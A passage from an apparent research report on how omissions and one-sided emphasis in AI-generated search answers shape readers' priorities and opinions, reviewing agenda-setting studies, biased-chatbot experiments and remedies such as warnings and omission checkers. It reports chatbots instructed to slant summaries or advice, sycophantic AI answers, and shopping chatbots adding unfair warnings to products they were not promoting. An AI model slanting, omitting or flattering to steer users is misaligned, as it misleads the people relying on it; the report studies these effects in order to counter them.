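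People trusted an answer slightly less (by 0.04 points) when they were told that AI had written it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that reshuffled the groups at random (p = 0.27). They were also less willing to share the AI version with a friend, by 0.14 points, and that difference remained significant in the stricter test. The "traditional search" version was the same text in the kind of box Google uses for featured snippets, not a list of links. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the AI label, but not whether people trust prose less than a list.

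Adding citations raised trust in the AI answers by 0.09 points. Trust was not detectably different when the researchers replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one. People spent the most time and clicked the most on the first question, but even a bad link in that answer had no clear effect on their trust.

An increase of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is small, and someone who doesn't click a link can't tell that it's broken. The score also combines completeness with four other qualities, so it can't show whether citations make an answer seem more complete. The links did affect behavior, since people spent about six seconds longer on each page that had them.

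Still, the result suggests that people find citations reassuring without checking them, and Pew's 1% click rate suggests they do the same in everyday searches. Even sound citations may not reveal an omission. A reader who followed every link in the weed answer could confirm that pulling, mowing and spraying work, but would learn about clover only if one of the cited pages mentioned it.

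## How omissions shape priorities and opinions

Someone who reads an answer about weeds that leaves out clover, and doesn't look any further, will probably never consider clover. The sixth premise is that unnoticed omissions like this change which issues and options people consider important, and what they believe about them. Communication researchers use the term agenda-setting for influence on which issues, or which aspects of an issue, people consider important. They have studied it since the 1968 US presidential election, mostly with newspapers and television.

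### Coverage and concern in Chapel Hill

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study in 1972. During the 1968 campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. They compared the replies with the newspapers, news magazines and television news available there. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that the voters' priorities closely matched the previous month's coverage.

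Researchers usually measure the match as a correlation between two rankings of the same issues, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. McCombs counts more than 300 studies that document agenda-setting and reports that the vast majority of the correlations are 0.5 or higher.

Any one of these correlations can be weak evidence, because the rankings are short. In Pamplona, Spain, in 1995, the ranking of residents' six main concerns had a correlation of 0.90 with coverage in the leading local newspaper and 0.66 with television news. Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation of 0.66 or more by chance about 9% of the time.

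Across hundreds of studies, chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlation between news coverage and public concern, but the correlation doesn't show that coverage causes concern. Editors may cover what readers already worry about, and a rise in crime could increase both coverage of crime and concern about it. Changes over time help a little in identifying the cause. In Buenos Aires, the correlation rose from 0.43 in September 1997 to 0.80 in October, just before an election. Voters may have been learning from the news, or the campaign may have drawn journalists and voters to the same issues.

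Surveys that ask people what news they follow can also create artificial correlations between people's answers and their political opinions, according to *Messages received*, an article on the political effects of media exposure. For example, someone who worries about crime may simply remember more crime stories.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, judged the existing evidence mixed. They noted that the most sophisticated survey comparison had found only modest effects, which varied with context, so they ran experiments using news they had edited themselves.

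### Newscasts with stories added and removed

Iyengar and colleagues paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch the evening news at Yale University on four consecutive days. The researchers had inserted real stories from an archive into the broadcasts, usually cutting another story to make room. Participants believed they were seeing the previous evening's broadcast from ABC or NBC.

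In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defences, while 15 people saw no defence stories. The second experiment, in February 1981, had three groups of 14 or 15 people. One group saw extra stories about defence, another about pollution and the third about inflation. Each group's newscasts left out the other two problems.

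Participants rated the importance of eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and again the day after the last. Four questions about each problem gave a score from 4 to 20. The table shows how far the final scores were above or below what the first scores predicted.

| Problem | Group that saw stories about it | Groups that saw none | Change in rank, group that saw stories |
|---|---|---|---|
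| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 | 6th to 2nd |
| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 | 6th to 4th |
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 | 5th to 2nd |
| Inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 | – |

The stories raised the importance participants gave to defence and pollution, but not to inflation. Iyengar and colleagues attribute the exception to a ceiling effect, since inflation's rating already averaged 18.5 out of 20. The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score. In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second with a gap of only 1.7 points between the groups, so the problems' scores must have been close together to begin with.

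For omission, the groups that saw no stories about a problem matter more. Among people who saw no stories about defence or pollution, the ranks of those problems stayed the same. The ranks are a better guide than the scores, which are calculated so that they average roughly zero across all participants. If one group scores above the prediction, the others will fall below it, so the negative scores of the groups that saw no stories are weak evidence that a problem loses importance when the news omits it.

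A few days of extra coverage therefore changed people's priorities, while a few days without coverage left them roughly unchanged. A longer absence may have more effect. According to the publisher's summary of Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters*, a later book that adds experiments and opinion surveys, ignored issues lose credibility with viewers.

An omitted item can also become a lower priority without anyone thinking less of it. When pollution rose from fifth to second, other problems had to move down. An answer that recommends weedkiller in detail may lower the priority of clover in the same way, even for a reader who already knows about clover.

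The newscasts may also have changed the standards viewers judged President Carter by, an effect known as priming. In the second experiment, the correlation between people's ratings of Carter's record on defence and of his overall performance was 0.88 in the group that saw defence stories and 0.53 in the other groups. Differences for pollution and inflation were in the same direction, but with so few people they could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in the car and bicycle experiments by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, people gave more weight to whichever features the description mentioned.

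None of the participants told the researchers that they suspected the study's real purpose. Iyengar and colleagues had made suspicion less likely by asking them not to watch the national news at home, because anyone who compared the two versions might have discovered the editing. The experiments show that an edited agenda can change priorities without arousing suspicion when people have nothing to compare it with.

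Viewers who raised more objections to the stories changed their priorities less (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew more about politics raised more objections. Viewers can resist a report on toxic waste this way, by objecting that it is overdone, but they have nothing to object to when the news leaves toxic waste out.

### Which issues, and which aspects of an issue

McCombs distinguishes an agenda of objects, such as public issues or candidates, from an agenda of attributes, the characteristics that describe each object. News coverage can influence whether people think about the environment at all, and whether they think of it mainly in terms of jobs, health or wildlife.

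The evidence for attributes is again mostly correlational. Tokyo residents' views of eight aspects of global environmental problems correlated at 0.78 with the emphasis Japanese newspapers gave them. In Indiana, the correlation was 0.71 for six aspects of a plan to build a large artificial lake.

Entity omission affects the first kind of agenda, because it removes an object, such as clover, from the set of remedies. Viewpoint omission is closer to the second kind. An answer on road pricing might cover congestion and revenue but leave out the cost to people who can't afford to live near their work. Readers would still know that road pricing is an issue, but might judge it only by its effects on congestion and revenue.

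Both matches are approximate. Participants in New Haven had heard of pollution before they watched the news, so the broadcasts could only change how important they thought it was. Someone who has never heard of clover lawns can't consider them important, so omitting an entity could have a larger effect than the news experiments suggest. A viewpoint is also more than an attribute, since two people can both care about the cost of road pricing and disagree about whether it is fair.

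A summary can change the emphasis without containing a false statement. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read about historical events in Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to make some summaries lean liberal or conservative while keeping them accurate, so the model changed only the framing, tone and emphasis. The experiment measured opinions on issues such as labour strikes, but not which aspects of the events people considered most important. Because the tone changed too, the experiment can't isolate the effect of emphasis.

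### Audiences that choose their own sources

The researchers chose what the New Haven participants watched. At home, people can choose a channel that already shares their priorities, so coverage may reflect an audience's concerns more than it shapes them. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), writing when audiences had far more choice than in 1980, expected findings on media effects to become unsettled again.

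In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla offered regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 of the 763 participants received the offer and watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The switch changed their beliefs, their attitudes and which issues they considered important, according to *Priority Theme Spotlight* from EGAP, a research network on governance and politics.

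Broockman and Kalla describe what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network chooses what to report based on whether it helps its own side. This is a form of omission, and both Fox and CNN practised it. Kalla pointed out that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about 15 times as much as CNN. Participants who switched channels saw new stories and also lost the old ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

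The results only partly answer the objection about choice. CNN's coverage changed the priorities of people who had chosen Fox, but Columbia Journalism Review reports that they went back to Fox when the study ended. According to PolitiFact, they were also more aware after four weeks of CNN that a channel sets an agenda by choosing which topics to cover. That fits the idea that people notice omissions more easily when they can compare two sources.

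McCombs finds the strongest agenda-setting among people who consider a subject relevant and feel uncertain about it. The correlation between newspaper coverage and people's priorities was 0.68 in this group and 0.29 among those with little interest. People who type a question into a search engine have chosen the subject themselves, and most are both interested and uncertain. They may therefore be unusually open to influence, although nobody has shown that the pattern carries over from news to search.

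The wording of a question can also change which issues and parties a chatbot emphasises. Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared chatbots, search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. For conventional queries, all three emphasised very similar issues and candidates. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news concentrated on the large ones. When a query mentioned the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted to different issues and parties.

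This counts against a simple version of the sixth premise. If a chatbot's answer covers much the same issues as the result list, reading one instead of the other won't change a voter's priorities much. In a small survey that accompanied the comparison, Geiß found that chatbots had influenced voters little so far, partly because few voters used them and partly because most who did asked conventional questions.

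### One-sided summaries on two-sided pages

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* provides the most direct evidence that one-sided summaries in search results change opinions. In April 2025, 2,004 Americans viewed a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

Each topic had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only those results. For everyone else, the page also included a 100-word summary, either at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the same results, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms.

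| Outcome (six-point scales) | Benefits-only summary, compared with no summary | Harms-only summary, compared with no summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 points (0.25 standard deviations) | −0.40 points (0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (0.09, not significant) | −0.35 (0.21) |
| Policy attitude | +0.06 (0.04, not significant) | −0.34 (0.23) |

The harms-only and benefits-only summaries each moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the side they presented. Only the harms-only summary clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Its effect on attitudes was also 0.26 points larger at the top of the page than in the middle. For the benefits-only summary, the effect of position could have been due to chance.

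The summaries drew only on the search results below them, so the control group had access to the same information. The side left out of the summary was still on the page, but repeating the other side in a paragraph changed people's opinions. The effect might be larger for people who read only the summary.

However, the design can't show how much of the effect comes from omission. A summary that covers only the benefits of raw milk differs from no summary in what it states, and from a balanced summary in what it leaves out. The experiment had no balanced summary. A full test would need four groups:

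| | Harms not in the summary | Harms in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits not in the summary | No summary (tested) | Harms only (tested) |
| Benefits in the summary | Benefits only (tested) | Both sides (not tested) |

The effect of leaving out the harms is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row. If the effects of the two sides add up, a balanced summary would move attitudes by 0.38 − 0.40, or almost nothing. Removing the harms would then raise attitudes by about 0.40 points, as much as stating them lowers attitudes.

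The two effects may not simply add together, though. Readers who see the harms next to the benefits might give more weight to one side, or become less certain about both. In the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, leaving out one side changed people's recommendations, but they read an article, not a summary on a results page.

The experiment also differed from real searching because people couldn't click on the results and hadn't chosen the question. They answered the survey straight after viewing the page, so the experiment can't show whether the changes lasted. The researchers didn't ask whether the summary seemed one-sided, so their data can't show whether people who noticed were influenced more or less than people who didn't.

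### Biased sources and flattery

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The experiment varied whether the information from an AI search system favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering).

The bias in the information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already heard of ranked-choice voting, which would make sense if they could fill in some of the missing information.

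A page from Syracuse University describes what appears to be the chatbot from this experiment. The chatbot drew on separate collections of sources for and against ranked-choice voting, and participants exchanged three to five messages with it. This setup resembles an omission during retrieval, where the opposing material never reaches the model, and it also resembles the chatbots tested by Sharma and colleagues. The experiment has the same limitation as the study of search summaries, because each version of the chatbot gained one set of arguments when it lost the other.

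The two experiments conflict on trust. People who trusted AI more were less susceptible to the biased information about voting in one, but generally more affected by the one-sided health summaries in the other. The voting experiment also found that people were more susceptible if they held "machine heuristic" beliefs, roughly that machines are more objective than people. People with these beliefs would presumably also trust AI more, so that experiment's result on trust is puzzling and needs to be replicated.

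### Studies that measure priorities

Most experiments on generated answers measure people's opinions on an issue, not how important they think it is. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring importance. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans acted as a city's mayor and divided its remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their budget with GPT-3.5, which the researchers had either left neutral or instructed to be liberal or conservative, and submitted a final budget.

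Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Dividing a fixed budget requires people to choose between priorities, much as ranking national problems does.

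The chatbots' persuasion techniques didn't differ significantly, but the aspects they emphasised did. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security, health and safety. This looks like influence over attributes. But the chatbots openly gave advice on the budget, and all four spending areas remained on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can change priorities, but it doesn't show that an omission can.

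For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, 352 Dutch news users listed the country's five most important issues every day for a week in October 2021. People who got their news mainly through Google Assistant tended to agree less with other participants about which issues mattered most than people who used Facebook or the public broadcaster's website did.

The assistant delivered items from news publishers and didn't write its own answers, so the study isn't evidence about generated search. Participants also chose their own channel, so people with unusual priorities may have been more likely to choose the assistant. The results didn't support any of the study's hypotheses.

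No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read generated answers that either include or omit an issue, then asked them how important that issue is. The New Haven design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give participants a week of generated news briefings, leave one problem out of the briefings for some participants, and compare how participants rank the importance of problems before and after.

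### Whether unnoticed gaps have more influence

Studies comparing people who noticed a bias with those who missed it provide little support for the assumption behind the worry about generated answers, that a bias influences people more when they don't notice it. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, people who noticed slanted search rankings shifted their opinions at least as much as those who didn't. Results for spoken answers were inconsistent.

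Fisher and colleagues found no difference either. When asked afterwards, 54% of people who had used a biased chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased, but their opinions and budgets moved about as much as everyone else's. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also don't report how many people called the neutral chatbot biased, so some of the 54% may have been guessing.

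An experiment that randomly gave some people a reason to suspect bias reached a different result. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the benefits of rent control. The three-round conversations were meant to change their minds. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party.

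Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). People who got that warning also wrote and argued more, which resembles the resistance of the New Haven viewers who raised objections.

These findings are compatible if people who notice a bias on their own have also read more of the biased material. Suppose the extra reading would have moved them 40% further, but noticing reduces the effect by 28%. They would then move 1.01 times as far (1.40 × 0.72) as people who didn't notice, and noticing would seem to make no difference. Randomly assigned warnings avoid this problem, so DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is better evidence that suspicion reduces influence.

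Participants were told about the bias, though, and didn't have to notice it themselves. They resisted more when the warning said ChatGPT was biased against their own party than when it mentioned bias in no particular direction. Someone who reads an answer that agrees with them has less reason to resist. ChatGPT was also arguing for the view that most economists hold, so resisting it didn't make people better informed.

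Even if 28% is right, a large difference in noticing between formats would make only a small difference to opinions. Let n be the share of people who notice a bias and r the reduction in its influence on them. If the influence on everyone else is 1, the average influence is

1 − n × r.

Suppose 20% of people notice a slant in a result list and 5% notice it in a generated answer. These are roughly the rates that Epstein's group found for a slanted list and a single spoken answer.

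| Reduction in influence among people who notice (r) | Average influence of the list | Average influence of the generated answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 28% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 19% |

With a 28% reduction, the generated answer is only about 4% more influential than the list, although people are four times as likely to notice the slant in the list. How much the answer leaves out and how many people read nothing else could easily matter more than how well it hides the omissions.

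The 28% comes from arguments that people could read and dispute. Noticing that an entity is missing probably works differently. A gardener who suspects that the weed answer is incomplete but looks no further still doesn't know about clover, so r is close to zero. If the gardener searches again and finds clover, the omission no longer has any effect, and r is 100%.

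## Ways to make omissions visible

Some remedies for unnoticed omissions try to make readers suspicious, while others name the missing item or show where to find it. Comparing how well each kind works can help explain why people overlook omissions. A general warning should be enough if they do so mainly because they trust the answer, but it will do little if nothing brings the missing item to mind.

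### Alerts on slanted search results

Epstein and colleagues tested warnings on 3,600 people, mostly Americans, just before the 2015 British election. The procedure was much like that of the Kadoodle experiments, but the search results were about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Two-thirds of the participants saw the pages favouring one candidate first. For the rest, the order alternated between the two candidates.

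A third of the participants got no alert. Another third saw a banner, placed above the results, that named the candidate the ranking favoured. The remaining third saw the same banner plus a label beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

| People who saw slanted results | No alert | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
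| Reported a bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Rise among people who reported a bias | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Rise among everyone else | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The banner cut the effect by 43%, and the banner with labels cut it by 65%. Both reductions are larger than the 28% DiGiuseppe and Robison achieved by warning people about ChatGPT, but the experiments measured different things.

Fewer than a quarter of people reported a bias even when a banner at the top of the page announced one. Some may have ignored the banner, but others probably read it and weren't bothered, or saw no need to repeat what it said. This is further evidence that the "bothered" question misses many people who know about a bias.

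Without an alert, people who reported the bias moved much further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. When the banner was the only alert, people who reported the bias moved slightly less than the others. Timing may explain the reversal. People who spot a slant unaided may already have read a lot of the slanted material. A banner appears before people have read anything, and it labels the candidate's dominance of the list as a bias.

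Epstein and colleagues conclude that awareness of the bias weakens the effect when an alert is present. Their figures support this only weakly. The gap between 16.7% and 23.6% is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. With the labels added, people who reported the bias moved slightly more than the others. The alerts clearly worked, and much of the improvement was among people who never reported a bias.

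The labels seem to have worked by changing what people read. The opposing candidate's pages began at the sixteenth result, and people who saw labels clicked on those pages more and spent more time on them than people who didn't. They could do so because the pages were still in the list. If a generated answer leaves out one side of a dispute, a label can't lead the reader to that side's pages, because the answer doesn't include them.

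Some of the improvement may also have been backlash. More people moved away from the favoured candidate with the labels than with no alert, and someone who votes against a candidate out of annoyance at the ranking isn't better informed.

Epstein and colleagues found that only alternating the results removed the effect completely, which is almost guaranteed by design because an alternating list favours no candidate. Their finding that people still moved by 13.8% when every page carried a label is more informative.

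These alerts were specific, unlike the general warning that "AI can make mistakes". Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on vaccination searches, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear factual information.

### Notices attached to generated answers

Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, tested notices on generated-style answers, which they wrote by hand. Each of 160 crowd workers read ten answers of about three sentences, to questions such as how the United States reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. Most workers also saw notices, of up to three kinds:

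- The source notice opened to show the passage behind the answer and a link to its web page.
- The confidence notice gave the system's certainty, as a percentage or as bars like those for a phone signal.
- The limitation notice described a possible weakness, such as a missing viewpoint or an outdated source. Good answers with accurate notices had none, because there was no weakness to report.

Half of the workers who saw notices were shown wrong ones. The source passage didn't support the answer, the confidence score was reversed, and the stated limitation was irrelevant, such as a warning about old information when the real problem was that one side of a controversy was missing. The researchers meant these irrelevant warnings to be easy to spot.

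Workers found answers less useful when the notices were wrong, and they rated wrong confidence scores lower. But wrong notices didn't reliably change their ratings of how well the system showed an answer's limitations (p = 0.088), and no one commented that the sources didn't match the answers. Some workers praised the wrong notices for encouraging critical thinking.

A reader who accepts an irrelevant warning might be worse off than one who gets no warning. Someone told that the weed answer may be out of date could check its publication date, find it recent, and feel reassured about an answer that still omits clover.

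Workers rated answers without notices as the most useful, whether or not the answers had flaws. A lower rating for a flawed answer could mean that the notice had alerted workers to the flaw, but workers also rated good answers lower when they came with notices. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that reading the notices may take more effort than it is worth.

The workers also judged whether each answer covered every aspect of the question. Flawed answers didn't score reliably worse on this, although in the same laboratory's Watergate study the ratings did reflect omissions. One reason may be that each worker in the notices study saw only good answers or only flawed ones, so they couldn't compare the two. The flaws included factual errors as well as omissions.

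The experiment can't show how well a limitation notice works alone, because it never appeared without the other two. Each combination of answer and notices also had only 16 workers.

### Knowing what a complete answer would contain

In both experiments, the researchers knew what was wrong because they had arranged it. Epstein and colleagues had four people score every page, and Łajewska and colleagues wrote their notices by hand. A real search system would have to find the problem itself, which is harder for an omission than for an error. It can flag an error by checking a sentence from the answer against a source, but to flag an omission it first needs a description of what a complete answer would contain.

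In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging whether a given word fitted the rule than at listing all the words that did. Larger models improved at both tasks, but the gap remained.

The models then reviewed lists with planted mistakes and caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The contrast is smaller after subtracting false alarms on correct lists, with detection rates of 0.30 for wrong inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, and the rate for omissions could be zero. Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can challenge an item that is on the list, but has to think of a missing item to notice its absence. Russo and Kolzow reached much the same conclusion about people and fault trees.

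Letting a model reason before it answered almost closed the gap on the word lists. Those lists have a simple rule that defines the complete set, unlike the remedies for a weedy lawn.

### Language models as checkers of medical notes

Medical notes are an easier case, because a recording of the consultation shows what the note could have included. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language models can find omissions in the kind of notes that AI "scribes" now draft for doctors. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one in which a fact had been removed, added or altered. A model acting as judge read the consultation transcript and assessed each note.

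The main measure was how often the judge scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Real users don't have a complete version of the note for comparison, so Fox and colleagues also tested the judges on single notes. The two judge versions that flagged the most notes flagged 40% and 42% of those with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.25, the same as for the warned readers in the earlier worked example. Rewording the instructions or having the judge vote eight times changed how many notes it flagged but didn't make it much better at distinguishing notes with omissions from complete ones.

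Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This worked better than asking whether anything was missing. It replaces one vague question with many specific ones.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question, most alarms | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| List and check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
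| List and check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

Even the better methods missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. They also failed when a note left out a fact in one place but included it in another, such as an examination finding that appeared in the diagnosis. This second failure matters less because the reader can still find the fact.

The general-question judges had to answer without reasoning first, so their results probably understate their ability. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better on single notes, flagging about a fifth of those with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. It was still much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions.

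The weakness may be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But doctors know what such a message should contain, unlike most people who search for a treatment.

A checker must also decide which omissions matter. When two models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a written standard, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a written standard, two other models reached 0.66. No equivalent standard covers all the questions people type into a search engine.

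The list-and-check method could still work for search, with the retrieved pages in place of the transcript. It could catch the omission of clover if one of those pages mentioned it and the model left it out of the answer. If no retrieved page mentioned clover, the checklist would omit it too.

### Marking where something is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an even easier task. The models saw a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

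The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines the model finds with the share of its listed lines that are actually missing. For example, a model that finds seven of ten missing lines and wrongly lists three others scores 70%. The best of 14 models averaged 71.2%. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

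Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is language models' attention mechanism, which links each word to other words in the input. A deleted line leaves no words to link to. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. Even a row of underscores helped, and the words "missing line" raised the average score from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

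The improvement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows models where to look, which might help them whatever caused their original difficulty.

Vague markers seem to work less well for people. In the fault-tree experiments, people assigned too little to the branch labelled "all other problems", which was such a marker. The models in AbsenceBench could look up the missing line in the original, but a reader who sees "other remedies omitted" has no original to consult unless the marker links to one.

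Newer results are mixed. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, gives 71.2% as the top score, but it covers only the original 14 models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) rebuilt the test in two ways and ran it on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about 99% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% on code in one version and 45% in the other. Claude 4 Sonnet is well over a year old, so current models may do better.

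High scores on poems don't mean that a model can spot a missing argument, as Fu and colleagues themselves point out. Two other tests from 2026 suggest that the broader weakness persists in newer systems:

- *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used photographs from which the researchers had removed an essential part of an object. Asked directly about that part, nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, recognised that it wasn't visible in 40% to 70% of the photographs. Three human annotators did so in 97.6%.
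- Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked AI agents that can search the web for recommendations where the obvious choice was no longer suitable, such as a trip that would normally include a museum that had just closed. Agents did up to 27.5 percentage points worse than when asked about the change directly. In more than half of the failures, they hadn't searched to check whether anything had changed.

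The agents could find the information but often didn't realise that they needed it. This resembles the difference between spontaneous and prompted noticing in people. As the photographs show, people can easily see an absence when someone tells them exactly what to look for, but search users rarely have that guidance.

### Putting the missing item on the screen

If people overlook gaps because nothing brings the missing item to mind, the most direct remedy is to show them the item. A search engine could do this in several ways, but researchers have tested few of them on readers.

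One option is to place the answer beside a varied list of results. Comparison helped people who read about two cars, and Google's result pages already show a list below many Overviews. But the experiment with summaries on raw milk and other health topics showed that such a list doesn't reliably correct a one-sided answer.

A better list might put the pages that differ most from the answer first. In the lawn example, an extract about clover would then appear next to an answer about weedkiller, where people could see it without clicking. Nobody appears to have tested this ordering.

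Another option is to end the answer with a line that names what it leaves out, such as "Not covered here: sowing clover, replacing the turf." Strictly speaking, clover would then no longer be an entity omission, and readers wouldn't have to notice anything themselves. The closest evidence is the car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, in which a full list of features made students less impressed by a description that covered only three. No experiment seems to have tested such a line under a generated answer.

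Naming an omitted viewpoint is less likely to be enough than naming an omitted option. Just mentioning clover lawns helps a reader who has never heard of them, but "some residents oppose the charge" gives none of the residents' reasons. A token sentence like that could even do harm by masking a slant, as one opposing link did in the search experiments.

Some tools go further and supply the missing side's arguments. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried one with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. The tool transcribed their discussion, generated personas for three stakeholders who weren't in the room, and listed what each might disagree with or find missing.

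One of these invented people was a local business owner worried about costs. Several groups then added questions about small businesses to their list for an expert panel. The students had already spent half an hour drafting questions without the tool, so it probably prompted some of the additions. One student described the tool as "blind spots on demand", and the students strongly agreed that it had led them to discuss missing perspectives.

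The study had no control group, however, so the students might have thought of small businesses if someone had simply asked them who was missing. They found the tool's questions less useful than the perspectives because some questions were too general or repeated the students' own. One student feared that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people. Fulay and Roy note that language models can caricature minority groups and predict their opinions less accurately than other groups' opinions.

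The tool also produces three absent people whatever the group has discussed, so it can suggest perspectives but can't indicate whether a discussion lacks anything important. Similarly, a fixed warning under every generated answer can't help readers tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

### Longer answers, false alarms and false balance

The average AI Overview has only 83 words. Naming four omitted options in three words each would make it about 14% longer, and adding two opposing arguments of 25 words each would make it 60% longer. Readers may skip the extra text, and workers in a study by Łajewska and colleagues preferred answers without additions. The extra text could be hidden behind a button, but only readers who already wanted more would press it.

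False alarms could be a bigger problem than length, and the share of warnings that are false depends on how common serious omissions are. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers lack something important, and that a checker performs as well on these 1,000 answers as the separate-step method did on medical notes. It would flag about 25 of the 100 incomplete answers and 24 of the 900 complete ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. The single prompt would find 37 of the incomplete answers but wrongly flag 56 complete ones. If half of all answers had serious omissions, about 90% of the separate-step method's warnings would be right.

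Readers who check several answers flagged as possibly incomplete and find nothing missing may start to ignore the flags. A warning that names the suspected omission is easier to judge than a general one. Someone who reads "this answer doesn't mention clover" can quickly decide whether clover is relevant, while someone who reads "this answer may be incomplete" has to search for a gap that might not exist.

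Remedies that add viewpoints can also mislead readers on settled questions. Alternating results between opposing sides is fair to two election candidates, but it would be a poor way to answer whether vaccines cause autism, because readers could take equal space as a sign that the evidence is evenly divided. Under this report's test, leaving out a discredited claim isn't an omission, since a good answer doesn't need it.

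But a system that omits only discredited claims has to identify them, and it may make mistakes. Health advice changes, and on political questions people often disagree about what is settled. Warnings carry a similar risk. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased made them resist a view that most economists hold.

Briefly explaining why an option was left out might reduce the risk of false balance. An answer about weeds could mention that some websites recommend vinegar, but that it also damages grass. This takes about a dozen words and tells the reader that the option exists and why the answer doesn't recommend it. The same technique can unfairly dismiss a good option, as it did when the shopping chatbots added warnings to the books they weren't promoting.
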